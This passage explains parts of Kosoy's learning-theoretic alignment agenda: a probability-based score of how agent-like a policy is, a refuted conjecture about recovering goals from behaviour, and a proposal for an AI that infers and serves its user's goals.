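Kosoy and Appel had earlier defined a score that counts policies instead of measuring their length. For a given goal, a policy's score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well as the one being scored. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, the score is 10 bits.

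The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a thermostat makes 1,000 decisions to switch the heating on or off, and only one sequence of decisions keeps the room at the right temperature. The thermostat scores 1,000 bits against a baseline of tossing a coin for each decision. If the baseline instead favours short programs, it produces the thermostat's 70-bit rule with a probability of about 2^(−70), so the thermostat scores at most about 70 bits. Kosoy and Appel suggest the second kind of baseline.

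*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a variant of Kosoy's main measure that also subtracts the length of the goal and prior. The variant never exceeds the main measure by more than a constant, but whether the two always nearly agree is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers the main measure because she can prove more about it. Such measures are especially important for physicalist agents, because there seems to be no physicalist version of AIXI to compare them with. The theory locates an agent by its source code, which an uncomputable agent like AIXI does not have.

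### Can behaviour reveal the goal?

The goal that gives a policy its highest score is a natural guess at what the agent wants. Kosoy conjectured that this guess is nearly unique for a perfect agent. The conjecture is that if AIXI behaves identically with two different goals, then near any given history the goals differ only in scale and zero point.

Squaring the utilities leaves the best outcome the same, but it isn't a counterexample because it changes the agent's attitude to risk. An agent with utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 prefers a certain 0.6 to an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5. Squaring reduces the value of the certain option to 0.36 and leaves the gamble at 0.5, so the agent then prefers the gamble.

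The reader also suggested changing the utilities only in situations the agent never enters, and this refuted the conjecture. Suppose a chess program never opens by advancing its king's knight's pawn. If we set the value of every game that begins this way to zero, the lowest possible value, the program's policy is still optimal. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated, though a weaker version may be true.

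The failure matters because Kosoy wants to use the measure for alignment. In her proposal, an AI system infers a person's goals from that person's policy and then pursues them much better than the person could. A better planner may reach situations the person never would, and the person's behaviour reveals least about what they want in those situations. Kosoy also expects that the goal can be inferred accurately only if the person is already close to a perfect agent, which would leave the AI system little to improve. For ordinary people, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of better planning. She hopes to avoid this by giving the system an advantage that does not depend on the inference, such as a faster computer.

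The proposal also needs a way to identify the user. Kosoy would use infra-Bayesian physicalism to determine which programs the universe runs, and a version of her measure to determine which of them are agents. The system would then take its user to be the agent with which it had the closest two-way causal contact when it was first switched on. Someone still has to choose the score above which a program counts as an agent, and Kosoy warns that with the wrong threshold, the system might serve a fly in the room.
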